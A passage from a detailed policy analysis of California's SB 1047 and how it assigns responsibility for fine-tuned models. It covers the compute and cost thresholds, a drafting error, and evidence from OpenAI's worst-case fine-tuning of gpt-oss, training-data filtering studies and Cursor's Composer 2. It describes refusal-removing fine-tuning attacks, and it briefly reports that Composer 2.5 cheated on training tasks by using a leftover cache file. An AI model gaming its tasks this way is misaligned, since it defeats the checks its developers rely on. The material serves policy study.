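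The floor probably responded to concerns from open-source developers, though they may not have proposed the figure. On August 8, Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face had warned about cheaper computing, but they had asked for regular updates instead of a fixed dollar amount. In his press release on the amendments, Wiener presented the floor as protection for startups that fine-tune open-source models. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) also reported that he believed the floor reflected concerns from the open-source community.

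It is not clear who proposed the rule on counting one's own compute. Anthropic did not request it in its letter. Calvin listed it under the heading "Open-source", which suggests where the request came from but does not identify who made it.

The origin of the causation amendment is also uncertain. Anthropic had proposed that a developer share liability for a catastrophe if its safety protocol fell short of best practice and the shortfall "materially contributed" to the catastrophe, even if someone downstream also helped cause it. The amendment used similar wording, but to describe when a developer should not be liable. The reasoning in Calvin's example is closer to a proposal supporters had made in the spring to consider whether an attacker could have done the same harm with models known to be safe.

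Other changes affecting original developers can be traced to Anthropic with more confidence. The company had asked the Legislature to abolish the Division, narrow enforcement before harm occurs, and make the quality of a developer's protocol a factor in judging reasonable care. The drafters adopted all three proposals, at least in part.

In its July letter, Anthropic also replied to critics who compared AI models to ordinary tools. It agreed that a court should not hold a laptop maker responsible if a terrorist plans an attack on one of its laptops, because the maker has no realistic way to prevent it. It argued that AI models are different because developers can train them to refuse destructive tasks and resist attempts to misuse them. This argument is strongest for companies that, like Anthropic, keep their weights on their own servers. When a company publishes its weights, other people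 can train the refusals away, so the publisher is closer to the laptop maker's position than Anthropic's argument implies. A supporter of the bill could still reply that the publisher, unlike the laptop maker, can test whether the refusals can be trained away before deciding whether to release the weights.

### Reactions before the final vote

Anthropic was mostly satisfied. In a letter to Newsom on August 21, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the new text was halfway between the original bill and the company's version. Anthropic (2024) now believed that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. One benefit it listed was that companies like itself might share responsibility for foreseeable downstream risks. The letter did not mention the missing 10 percent. Anthropic's remaining complaints concerned audits, court orders before harm, customer checks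 by cloud providers, the 72-hour reporting deadline and whistleblower rules.

The advocacy group Consumer Watchdog described the $10 million minimum as more protection for open-source models, and said the original model's developer would be responsible for fine-tuning that cost less. Critics defending open-source developers objected to this responsibility. A company that published its weights now had a softer standard and a limit on causation, but it was still responsible for the cheap modifications that strangers were most likely to make.

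Russell Wald, deputy director of the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI, said in a statement to the Los Angeles Times that the amendments were "more about optics than substance" (*This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears*, 2024). He said they appeased a couple of leading AI companies but did little for universities and open-source communities. He spoke before the new text was published. His criticism is too harsh regarding universities that only fine-tune models, since they gained a protection that regulators could not remove. It is fairer about their access to new models, which depended on whether companies such as Meta would keep publishing weights. Meta declined to discuss the amendments.

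The institute's co-director, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had published the best-known academic case against the bill in a Fortune commentary on August 6. Li (2024) objected that the bill would hold a model's original developer liable for its misuse, along with the person who misused it. She wrote that developers, "particularly budding coders and entrepreneurs", could not predict every use. She also argued that a mandatory kill switch would make people afraid to build on downloaded programs, and that the bill would cut students off from the models they study.

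Two of these objections were weak after the amendments were published. A budding coder who spent less than $10 million on compute had no duties as a developer. In *Dear Fei-Fei*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus answered the kill-switch objection by noting that the requirement did not apply to open-source models outside the original developer's control. Li's first objection still applied when a well-funded original developer had failed to take reasonable care and its model had materially enabled the harm. Her concern about universities depended on what those developers chose to publish.

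She remained influential after the version of the bill she had criticized was amended. Fortune (2024) reported on August 26 that Representative Nancy Pelosi and other members of Congress had sided with her. Pelosi called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed".

Two of those members, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024), had already responded to the amendments in an August 19 letter to the Assembly's speaker. They credited Wiener with great improvements but asked the Assembly to reject the bill. They did not repeat the claim from Lofgren's August 7 letter about developers shutting down downstream products. Wiener had replied to that letter on August 11, writing in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024) that some of her claims were inaccurate.

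Lofgren and Anna Eshoo now argued that the bill would push developers to keep their most capable models closed. They added that a California restriction on publishing dangerous derivatives would be futile, because Californians could download derivatives published in another state. This is a good argument against relying on modifiers to obey the law, but below the threshold the bill relied on the original developer and gave modifiers no duties. Wiener pointed out that the bill would apply to any company offering services to Californians, wherever it was based.

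Martin Casado, a general partner at the venture capital firm a16z, called the amendments "window dressing" in a post quoted in SC Media's *Changes to controversial California AI safety bill fail to satisfy critics*. From the New World's *The Endgame of California's Anti-AI Bill* acknowledged that the bill had improved, mainly by removing criminal liability, but warned that its fines could still bankrupt any individual or small company that published a model. That warning was hard to reconcile with the new minimum, since an individual could not become a developer without spending more than $10 million on compute. The bill also capped penalties at a share of the training compute's cost, although damages could be much higher.

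In Stanford Law School's *Is a “Rogue AI” Catastrophe Coming?*, Stanford law professor Mark Lemley acknowledged that the changes had reduced the harm to open-source developers but thought compliance would still be a significant burden. He said these developers could not track changes to their code or make sure that an off switch worked. The shutdown rule did not require an off switch to work on copies outside a developer's control. Tracking was a more realistic concern, because the bill still required developers to take reasonable care that others could trace a model's actions, and any resulting harm, back to the model.

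The sponsors did not offer to move responsibility for cheap modifications away from the original developer. They repeated that developers already owed reasonable care under ordinary tort law. According to the Carnegie Endowment, Wiener argued that the bill encouraged companies to reduce risks at the source without unduly burdening people who work with open models. Mowshowitz added that developers of both open and closed models were responsible if their lack of care materially enabled a catastrophe, even if someone else had modified the model first.

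The criticism after August 22 did not change the rule, as the side-by-side texts in LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB1047 Compare Versions* (2024) show. The Assembly passed the bill on August 28. The vote was 48 to 16 according to the official history on FastDemocracy, but 49 to 15 according to Wiener's press release that day.

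## How the final text would have sorted modified models

Five definitions in the enrolled bill together determine who answers for a modified model. Before 2027, a model is covered if someone trained it with more than 10^26 FLOP at a cost above $100 million, or created it "by fine-tuning a covered model" with at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP at a cost above $10 million. Developers must calculate both costs using their reasonable assessment of average cloud compute prices when the run began, even if they own their chips or get a discount.

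A developer is the person who does that training or fine-tuning, and a group acting in concert counts as one person.

Fine-tuning means adjusting the weights of a covered model or a covered model derivative "by exposing it to additional data". This wording leaves the treatment of some common techniques unclear. People can average the weights of two models, or edit weights directly to suppress refusals, without training on any data. Those changes are probably not fine-tuning, in which case they could never make anyone a developer. An adapter is a small set of extra weights trained while the original weights stay fixed, so a modifier could argue that training one doesn't adjust the covered model's weights. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from graded attempts at a task, and producing the attempts can take much of the compute. The text doesn't specify whether that compute counts toward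 the fine-tuning threshold.

As in June, the drafters meant every other copy of a covered model, modified or not, to be a covered model derivative. They got the wording about fine-tuned copies wrong, so the test below follows what they evidently meant.

### A test in four steps

1. Was the starting model a covered model, or a copy or derivative of one? If not, the fine-tuning rules don't apply, and the result is covered only if its training passed 10^26 FLOP and $100 million.
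2. Did the change adjust the weights by training on more data? If not, the result is a derivative.
3. Did one person, or a group acting together, use at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP to do it? If not, the result is a derivative.
4. Did that compute cost more than $10 million at average cloud prices when the run began? If not, the result is a derivative. If it did, the result is a new covered model, and whoever fine-tuned it is its developer.

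| Result | The modifier's duties | The original developer's duties |
|---|---|---|
| Derivative outside the original developer's control | None | Before release, test for risks from modification, take reasonable care over safeguards and traceability, and withhold the model if the risk is unreasonable |
| Derivative on the original developer's servers | None | The same, plus security, shutdown capability and incident reports for that copy |
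| New covered model | All of a developer's duties | Before releasing its own model, test whether others could use it to create a dangerous covered model |
| Model outside the bill | None | None |

A large AI company could face a restriction that a startup making the same small change would not. The ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk applies to "a developer" and covers any covered model or derivative, not just the developer's own. It therefore seems to apply to a company that had trained one covered model and then released a cheap fine-tune of a competitor's covered model.

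### Six modified models

In these examples, compute costs $1 per 10^18 FLOP, and the original is a covered model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP for $120 million, unless the table gives something else.

| Change | Result | Who has duties for the result |
|---|---|---|
| Software built around the model | Derivative | Original developer |
| 10^22 FLOP of fine-tuning, costing $10,000 | Derivative | Original developer |
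| 4 × 10^25 FLOP, costing $40 million | New covered model | Modifier |
| 4 × 10^25 FLOP, costing $8 million | Derivative | Original developer |
| Two unconnected firms add 2 × 10^25 FLOP each, in turn | Derivative | Original developer |
| 5 × 10^25 FLOP added to a model that was never covered | Probably outside the bill | Probably nobody |

If a travel company connects the model to a booking system and lets it search the web, the result is a derivative no matter how much the company spends, because the weights haven't changed. The original developer's protocol must explain how its tests assess changes of this kind. The developer's duties on shutdown and incident reports also apply if the travel company sends its requests to the developer's servers, but not if it has downloaded the weights.

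The $10,000 run can train a trillion-weight model on about 1.7 billion tokens. It uses 1/3,000 of the threshold amount of compute and costs 1/1,000 of the threshold amount of money, so the modifier would have had no obligations under the bill.

The modifier who spends $40 million has all of a developer's duties, starting before the training run begins. Those duties also cover abilities the model gained in its original training. The modifier must send the Attorney General a statement of compliance within 30 days of first using or releasing the model. It can't rely on the original developer's statement, because only derivatives are exempt from a new filing and this model doesn't legally count as one.

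If the average price falls to 20 cents per 10^18 FLOP, the same run costs $8 million and the modifier has no duties under the bill. The original model remains covered, because its cost is fixed at the start of its own training. Its developer is therefore responsible for a version that someone else has retrained using a third as much compute as the original training. A modifier could avoid the duties by waiting for prices to fall. At 30 cents the run costs $12 million and the modifier takes on every duty in the bill, but at 25 cents it costs exactly $10 million, which does not exceed the floor.

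The two firms that each add 2 × 10^25 FLOP spend $20 million apiece. Under the rule announced in the *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, neither has a developer's duties unless they planned the work together.

The status of the final copy is less clear, because the definitions of a covered model and a derivative depend on how much fine-tuning produced the model, not who did it. The August amendment protected the second firm but still allowed a strict reading, possible since June, that makes the copy a covered model without a developer. Treating each fine-tuning run separately is more sensible, since it keeps the original developer responsible.

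The enrolled bill's definition of "fine-tuning" excludes further training of a model that was never covered. In June, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection summarised the definition as adjusting the weights of "a trained model", which would have included such training. Under the narrower wording, the resulting model is covered only if it meets the test for new models. If a company adds 5 × 10^25 FLOP to Meta's Llama 3.1, which took 3.8 × 10^25 to train, the total is 8.8 × 10^25 and the result is not covered.

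The answer is harder to determine if the original took 8 × 10^25 FLOP and cost $80 million, and the second company's training brings the total to 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP and $130 million. If a court counts all the training, the model is covered, but neither company did enough of it to be a developer. If the court counts only the second company's share, the model isn't covered. Either way, it seems nobody has to test it. A single company that did both stages would have been the developer.

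Some legal summaries would have misled the second company. Morgan Lewis (2024) described the fine-tuning test without mentioning that the original model must be a covered model, and the National Law Review referred to adjusting the weights of "an existing model". A reader of either could have concluded that a company spending $50 million to fine-tune any open-weight model would take on a developer's duties.

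### Which threshold binds

A modifier has to pass both the compute threshold and the cost floor, so the harder one decides. If p is the price in dollars of 10^18 FLOP, then:

fine-tuning needed to become a developer = the larger of 3 × 10^25 FLOP and (10^25 ÷ p) FLOP

Under the final text, a fine-tuned version of a covered model counted as a new covered model only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP and cost more than $10 million. Which threshold was harder to meet depended on the price of compute. At about 33 cents per 10^18 FLOP, 3 × 10^25 FLOP costs $10 million. At higher prices, such as $1, any fine-tuning that meets the compute threshold also exceeds the cost threshold. At lower prices, the cost threshold requires more compute, so at 20 cents a modifier would have to use more than 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

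Whether Zvi Mowshowitz was right that prices would fall below that point by January 2027 depends on how much a chip costs to rent and how fast it works. The cost of a run is:

cost = FLOP ÷ (chip speed in FLOP per second × 3,600) × hourly rent

The table applies this to 3 × 10^25 FLOP for two illustrative speeds that a chip might sustain during training. Sustained speeds are often less than half the chip's advertised maximum.

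| Hourly rent per chip | Cost at 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second | Cost at 10^15 FLOP per second |
|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | $10.4 million | $4.2 million |
| $1.20 | $25 million | $10 million |
| $2 | $41.7 million | $16.7 million |
| $4 | $83.3 million | $33.3 million |

For a run starting in late 2026, the floor would have mattered only if the faster chip rented for less than $1.20 an hour, or the slower one for less than 48 cents. At $2 an hour or more, the compute threshold would still have been the deciding test for both chips.

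The number format used in training also affects the cost of reaching the compute threshold. The bill counts all integer and floating-point operations equally, but chips typically process 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit ones. A modifier who trains with 8-bit numbers can therefore reach the threshold for less money.

Cheaper compute would also have meant fewer new covered models to modify. At 20 cents, a company would need more than 5 × 10^26 FLOP to spend over $100 million on a new model, five times as much compute as at $1.

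### The mistake in the derivative clause

In August, the drafters added the $10 million condition to two definitions in nearly the same words. It works in the definition of a covered model, which requires a run to be both large and expensive. It has the wrong effect in the definition of a derivative, where the enrolled text includes a copy fine-tuned with compute "not exceeding" 3 × 10^25 FLOP only if the cost "exceeds" $10 million.

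Read literally, the definition leaves out the cheap fine-tunes it was meant to include. At $1 per 10^18 FLOP, a fine-tuned copy is a derivative only if the run used more than 10^25 FLOP but no more than 3 × 10^25. A $20 million run falls in that range, but a $10,000 run does not, nor does almost any fine-tuning a hospital, hobbyist or small startup would do. If the price falls below 33 cents per 10^18 FLOP, no fine-tuned copy qualifies, because even 3 × 10^25 FLOP costs less than the $10 million minimum.

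Read literally, the clause would also treat similar changes differently. Removing a model's refusals by editing its weights would create a derivative, but removing them with a $10,000 fine-tune would not.

The drafters seem to have made a mistake in logic. If a new covered model requires a run that is both large and expensive, the remaining runs are those that are small or cheap. The clause should therefore have covered runs that used at most 3 × 10^25 FLOP *or* cost at most $10 million. Before August, the clause had only the compute limit, as Foley's July summary shows. LegiPlex's comparison shows the faulty wording in the August 22 text, so it was already there when both houses voted.

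The large run that costs $8 million is too cheap to create a covered model, but at 4 × 10^25 FLOP it uses too much compute for the derivative clause. Deleting the misplaced cost condition would not help, because the compute limit would still exclude the run.

The definitions of "developer" and "covered model" also differ on which model a modifier can start from. A person can become a developer by fine-tuning "an existing covered model or covered model derivative", but the result is a covered model only if it comes from fine-tuning "a covered model". Read strictly, the narrower wording could exempt almost every outside modifier, because a downloaded copy is itself a derivative. A court would probably have rejected that reading, since the definition of a developer treats fine-tuning a derivative as one way to train a covered model.

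Together, the two errors would have given someone modifying a model a better argument. If a $10,000 fine-tune were not a derivative, someone could have downloaded it, added $40 million of training and claimed to have fine-tuned neither a covered model nor a derivative.

The inflation provision creates a smaller mismatch. From 2026 it adjusts "the dollar amount in this subdivision", meaning the subdivision that defines a covered model. The separate $10 million figure in the definition of a derivative has no inflation adjustment. After a year of 3 percent inflation, the covered model figure would be $10.3 million, while the derivative figure would still be $10 million. Even with the logic corrected, a large fine-tuning run costing $10.1 million would then be in neither category.

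### How sponsors and law firms read it

The sponsors' summaries described the rule the drafters meant to write. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* defined a derivative as a copy or modified version of a covered model and stated that a person who fine-tunes with less than $10 million of compute has no obligations. Mowshowitz wrote that the original developer stays responsible for fine-tuning below either threshold. However, his guide's opening summary mentioned only the $10 million, so a modifier who relied on it after spending $20 million on 2 × 10^25 FLOP would have reached the wrong conclusion.

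Law firms gave their clients three different versions of the derivative clause. Davis Wright Tremaine (2024) reproduced the clause, including the error, without comment. Inside Global Tech, a blog of the law firm Covington, reversed the compute limit and wrote that fine-tuned derivatives must have used at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP of compute costing more than $10 million. That is the test for a new covered model, so this version would have classed the largest modifications as derivatives, a category meant for the smallest. Pillsbury (2024) left out both numbers and counted any fine-tuned covered model as a derivative. This is right for ordinary fine-tuning but would also make the $40 million model a derivative.

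### How a court might have resolved it

A court would have had good reasons to correct the clause. Read literally, it makes the original developer test for derivatives that cost $20 million but not those that cost $10,000, which serves no purpose anyone had proposed. The committee's June analysis shows what the category was for, and it would probably have carried more weight than an advocacy group's explanation. The bill also still contained the instruction to construe the act liberally. A court could have read the clause to cover every fine-tuned copy that was not itself a new covered model, which would have made the original developer responsible for both the cheap fine-tunes and the $8 million run.

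An original developer facing a penalty would have argued for the literal text. It could have said that "exceeds" has a plain meaning, and that a company should not pay up to 10 percent of the cost of its training compute for breaking a rule the Legislature never wrote. The argument has some force, particularly for the large run, where a court would have had to override both the compute limit and the cost condition.

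Even without the correction, the Attorney General might have been able to sue the original developer over a cheap fine-tune. The developer's protocol had to explain how its tests assessed post-training modifications, which included fine-tuning of any size. The developer also had to take reasonable care to prevent the covered model itself from materially enabling a critical harm. If an attacker spent $10,000 fine-tuning the published weights, those weights might well have enabled the attack even if the modified copy was not legally a derivative.

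A court could also have avoided the error by using the clause on software. Under that clause, a copy combined with other software is a derivative, and anyone who uses a fine-tuned copy normally runs it with other software. But a court would probably have been reluctant to rely on this argument, because it would also make the $40 million model a derivative. The error would mainly have weakened the explicit duty to evaluate derivatives and given defendants something to litigate.

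### What the original developer still owed above the threshold

Mowshowitz wrote that when someone fine-tunes a model above both thresholds, the new model is the modifier's responsibility "rather than yours". This is right about duties attached to the new model, such as audits and incident reports. But the original developer still had duties before releasing its own model. Its protocol had to describe how its tests addressed the possibility that someone would use the model to "create another covered model" in a way that might cause or materially enable a critical harm.

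That wording probably included large fine-tuning jobs, because the bill defined the resulting models as ones "created by fine-tuning a covered model". It would also have included using one model as a tool to build another, for example to generate its training data.

The bill did not specify how much testing this required. An original developer could hardly have spent $40 million on a trial run for every dangerous skill a modifier might want to teach. It could have fine-tuned the model on a small sample of relevant data, measured how quickly the skill improved, and estimated what a larger run would produce. Whether that was enough would have depended on the standard of reasonable care, including what other developers did. The bill required the Government Operations Agency to issue guidance on the duties by January 2027. Developers would have had to consider this guidance but not necessarily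 follow it.

If the $40 million model helped cause a catastrophe, the Attorney General could have sued the modifier over its own protocol, tests and safeguards, and the original developer over what it had failed to do before release. The original developer would have a much stronger defence that its release did not materially enable the harm if the dangerous ability came from the modifier's training rather than the published model.

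## Whether fine-tuning compute tracks risk

From June 2024 onward, SB 1047 treated a modified model as a copy of the original developer's model unless the modifier had used enough fine-tuning compute to make it a new one. The Assembly's privacy committee doubted this test even as it proposed the fixed threshold, because fine-tuning jobs millions of times smaller than the threshold can visibly change a model's behaviour. The committee expected better evidence to emerge, and there is now some on how much ability a given amount of fine-tuning adds and how much of that an original developer can prepare for.

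### Large gains from cheap changes

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, a review available before Wiener introduced the bill, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) examined fourteen ways of improving a finished model. They measured each improvement by its compute-equivalent gain. If a model with a web browser answers questions as well as an unmodified model trained with five times the compute, the gain is 5. Most of the improvements had a gain above 5 and many were above 20, while the fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 percent as much as the original training.

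The last column below applies each share to a covered model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP.

| Fine-tuning | Compute-equivalent gain | Share of original training | Same share of a covered model |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT, to use a web browser | More than 13 on answering questions | About 0.01 percent | 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP |
| Toolformer, to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | More than 20 on facts, maths and dates | About 0.1 percent | 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP |
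| InstructGPT, to follow instructions | More than 3,900 on following instructions, none on many other language tests | About 0.31 percent | 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP |
| A small model, on a larger model's explanations | About 10 | About 2.5 percent | 3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| A large model, on carefully cleaned technical text | About 5 on science and engineering tests, more than 67 on maths | About 10 percent | 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP |

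The original developer would have remained responsible in all five cases under both the 25 percent rule and the fixed threshold. Even the case that used the most compute reached only 40 percent of the fixed threshold of 3 × 10^25 FLOP. The amount of compute also poorly predicts the size of the gain. Measured as a share of the original model's training compute, WebGPT's browser training used a thousandth as much as training on technical text did, yet its gain on its own tests was larger than the technical text's gain in science.

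The comparison is rough, because equal gains on different kinds of test aren't equivalent. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and had little confidence in any single estimate. They noticed that larger gains tended to take more compute, either for fine-tuning or for running the model afterwards. So compute and ability are related, but nothing in their data suggests that a model becomes a different kind of model when fine-tuning reaches a quarter of its original training compute.

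Some of the improvements needed no fine-tuning at all. Showing a model a few solved examples gave a gain above 26 on one set of language tests, and asking it to reason step by step gave a gain above 9 on many tests. Both methods add computation when the model is used, because it has to process more text for each answer. Under SB 1047, these changes could never have made anyone a developer, however much they improved the model.

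DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, later reported the cost of a much more ambitious change. In a September 2025 article in Nature, it said it had spent about $294,000 to turn its general model V3 into the reasoning model R1, most of it on reinforcement learning. That paid for about 147,000 hours on Nvidia H800 chips. If each chip sustained 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, the total was about 2 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a hundredth of the fixed threshold. According to VentureBeat, V3 and R1 caused a panic in Silicon Valley by matching the best models at a much lower cost.

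None of these figures measures danger, because a model that gets better at maths does not necessarily get better at designing weapons. Measuring danger requires deliberately trying to make a model dangerous and testing how dangerous it becomes.

### OpenAI's attack on its own model

Before publishing the weights of gpt-oss-120b in 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). Other people can remove an open-weight model's safeguards at little cost, so the researchers tested a version that no longer refused dangerous requests. For biology, they added specialist data and practice with a web browser. They used OpenAI's own reinforcement learning methods, which few attackers could match.

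They had in mind an attacker with technical skill, access to specialist data and a seven-figure compute budget, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch.

A seven-figure budget is below SB 1047's $10 million floor regardless of the price of compute. At the 2024 price of about $1 per 10^18 FLOP, it buys between 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, at most a third of the fixed threshold. This budget is the imagined attacker's, not a measurement of what OpenAI used. If gpt-oss-120b had been a covered model, the bill would have made OpenAI responsible for everything this attacker did to it.

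The extra training substantially improved the model's scores on many biology tests, partly because it had stopped refusing and partly because it had learned more. The researchers compared it with o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. On OpenAI's biology tests, the fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the others. On tests run with the nonprofit SecureBio, the two were about equal. The fine-tuned model was worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even though the researchers had trained it for that task.

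According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that the model had not reached the High level in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity, and the company published the weights.

OpenAI's test is the best evidence that an original developer can do roughly what SB 1047 asked, but it also shows the limits of such testing. OpenAI applied additional reinforcement learning to a model that had already undergone a lot of it, and expected targeted rather than dramatic improvements. The researchers did not give the competing open-weight models the same treatment, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could do with those models.

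More importantly, the result depends on how capable the model was before fine-tuning. A fine-tuning run that leaves one model just below a dangerous level could push a stronger one past it. The research group Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its combined index of benchmark results. A reassuring test of a model from August 2025 is therefore weak evidence about the open-weight models of late 2026.

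### Safeguards that survive fine-tuning

A publisher would be in a much stronger position if its safeguards survived further training. Most are applied after a model has learned dangerous material, and further training can bring that material back. In *Deep Ignorance*, from the same month as OpenAI's study, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep the model from learning it in the first place.

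The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each. For some, they first removed documents about biology that could have dangerous uses. A program searched every document for a list of suspicious terms. The stricter version of the filter dropped any document with at least two of the terms, which removed about 8 percent of the initial training data. In the other version, a small language model reviewed some of the flagged documents and restored the harmless ones. The filtering used less than 1 percent of the total training compute, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

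They then attacked the filtered models by fine-tuning them on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. The models still resisted substantially, and for more than ten times as long as models with the older kinds of safeguard. The largest attack used:

6 × (6.9 × 10^9) × (3 × 10^8) ≈ 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP

That is about 0.05 percent of the compute used to train the model, and less than one two-millionth of SB 1047's fixed threshold. The models' small size explains only part of the gap with the threshold. For a model with a trillion weights, the same 300 million tokens would take 1.8 × 10^21 FLOP, which is still only 1/17,000 of the threshold. Filtering made low-compute attacks harder, but O'Brien and colleagues did not test anything close to the amount of fine-tuning for which the original developer would have remained responsible under the bill.

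They also found that a filtered model can still use dangerous material it never learned if someone supplies it, for example through a search tool. None of the defences they tried, alone or combined, withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied documents.

OpenAI's results with filtering were less encouraging. It filtered harmful material out of gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues then compared the model with a version of o4-mini that they had trained to stop refusing and whose biology data had not been halved. The two did about equally well on biology tests. The studies don't necessarily conflict, because O'Brien and colleagues removed nearly everything that looked suspicious from a small model's training data, while OpenAI kept about half the data in several biology datasets and trained a much larger model. Nobody has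 shown that strict filtering works as well at the scale of a covered model.

If it does, it strengthens the case for regulating the original developer. Only that developer can filter the initial training data, and the filtering has to happen before training, when SB 1047's first duties applied.

### When the modifier does most of the training

The fine-tuning in the 2023 review rarely used more than a few percent of the original compute. By 2026, at least one company, the programming software maker Cursor, had used more compute on someone else's model than the original developer had. Cursor launched a coding model called Composer 2 on March 19, 2026. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* reported that the launch post did not name the underlying model. A developer examining Cursor's network traffic found a reference to Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from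 the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Cursor confirmed the connection within hours, and a co-founder called the omission a mistake.

In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said the company had used Kimi through an authorised commercial partnership with Fireworks AI, a hosting firm.

Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, said that about a quarter of the total compute behind Composer 2 came from the Kimi base and the rest from Cursor's own training, according to VentureBeat. Cursor first trained the model on a large amount of code, then used reinforcement learning on programming tasks. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) reports that the score on Cursor's own benchmark rose from 36.0 to 61.3. The gain was smaller on a public test of fixing software in several languages, where Composer 2 scored 73.7, while Kimi scored 65.1 in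 Cursor's setup and 73.0 in Moonshot's.

Within one company's training programme, more compute brought more ability. Cursor also checked this by giving three versions of a smaller model different amounts of extra training on code, then identical reinforcement learning. The versions that had become better at predicting code also did better after reinforcement learning.

Cursor's reinforcement learning made the model more likely to solve a problem, both on an average attempt and at least once in several attempts. The second result suggests that the model could now solve problems it could not solve before. This is evidence against some researchers' view that fine-tuning mostly brings out abilities a model already has. If that view is right, the original developer would deserve much of the responsibility even for a heavily modified model.

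Heavy training can also produce behaviour that the original developer never saw. Composer 2.5, a successor that started from the same Kimi weights, learned to cheat on some of its training tasks, according to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*. When it had to rebuild deleted features of a program, it once found a leftover cache file and used it to work out what a deleted function had looked like. Cursor noticed because it was monitoring the training, which Moonshot had no opportunity to do.

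### Composer 2 under the three rules

Published figures are enough to apply only one of the bill's three tests for modifiers, the 25 percent rule, with any confidence. Cursor's technical report gives neither a FLOP total nor a cost.

| Rule | What is known about Composer 2 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| More than 25 percent of original compute (June 5) | About 300 percent, by Robinson's account | No longer a derivative, but a covered model only if its training passed 10^26 FLOP and $100 million |
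| At least 3 × 10^25 FLOP on a covered model (June 20) | No published total for Cursor's training | Doesn't apply unless Kimi K2.5 was a covered model |
| The same, at a cost above $10 million (August) | No published cost | Doesn't apply unless Kimi K2.5 was a covered model |

Kimi K2.5 was almost certainly too small to be covered. It has 1.04 trillion weights but uses only 32 billion of them on each token. Moonshot trained its predecessor on 15 trillion tokens and then continued with about 15 trillion more, according to Hugging Face's *Kimi K2.5*; Moonshot's own report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), gives the same figure for the second stage. The usual rule of thumb gives:

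6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (3 × 10^13) ≈ 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP

This is about a seventeenth of the threshold for a covered model. If Robinson's ratio is right, Cursor added roughly 1.7 × 10^25, for a total of about 2.3 × 10^25. These are estimates, but the true total would have to be about four times higher to reach 10^26. Probably nobody would have had duties for Composer 2 under any of the three versions of the bill.

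On these estimates, Cursor's training used less than 3 × 10^25 FLOP, even though it accounted for three quarters of the total compute. If the fixed threshold had applied to models of every size, it would have left Moonshot responsible for Composer 2. The drafters avoided this result by applying the threshold only to covered models, for which 3 × 10^25 FLOP is never more than 30 percent of the compute used to train the original model.

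Cursor's estimated 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP of training would be only 14 percent of the original compute if it were added to a model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, and it would not cross any of the three thresholds. A company that kept Cursor's three-to-one ratio of added to original compute would add 3.6 × 10^26 FLOP to that larger model and, at 2024 prices, cross all three.

Cursor's training also shows how hard it can be to count compute. Fireworks AI ran the model's practice attempts for reinforcement learning on clusters in the United States and Europe. It is unclear whether Robinson's three-quarters figure includes that work, or whether SB 1047 would have counted it.

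The share for Composer 2.5 may be higher still. The newsletter *Model Drop* put Cursor's part at 85 percent of total compute (handyai, 2026), but the text of Cursor's announcement doesn't give a figure. The announcement does say Cursor is training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute. Under SB 1047, Cursor would have been the original developer of that model, so no rule on modifiers would have been needed.

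### Whether any open-weight model has passed 10^26 FLOP

No open-weight model is known for certain to have used more than 10^26 FLOP in training. The strongest candidate is Grok 3, which Elon Musk's company xAI trained on roughly 200,000 chips. At a sustained 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second each, these chips would pass 10^26 FLOP in about two weeks. TechBriefly (2026) reported that Musk confirmed in February 2026 that xAI would publish the model, but this doesn't show that xAI has released it.

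Another candidate is Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced in July 2026. It has 2.8 trillion weights and may rival the best American systems, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). Its size alone doesn't put it over the threshold of 10^26 operations. If K3 uses the same proportion of its weights as K2.5, about 86 billion would be active, and Moonshot would have needed roughly 190 trillion tokens to reach the threshold, more than six times what it used for K2.5.

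So two years after the veto, the bill's rules for modifiers might have applied to very few open-weight models, or none. Publishers who feared the law in 2024 would have welcomed this. It also means a compute threshold can miss open-weight models close to the frontier and everything people build on them.

### What an original developer can answer for

Supporters of SB 1047 can cite much of this evidence. Changes that take little compute can matter greatly, and much of what they bring out was learned in the original training. Unlike someone who later makes a small change to the model, the original developer can filter the training data, test the model by attacking it before release, and decide not to publish it.

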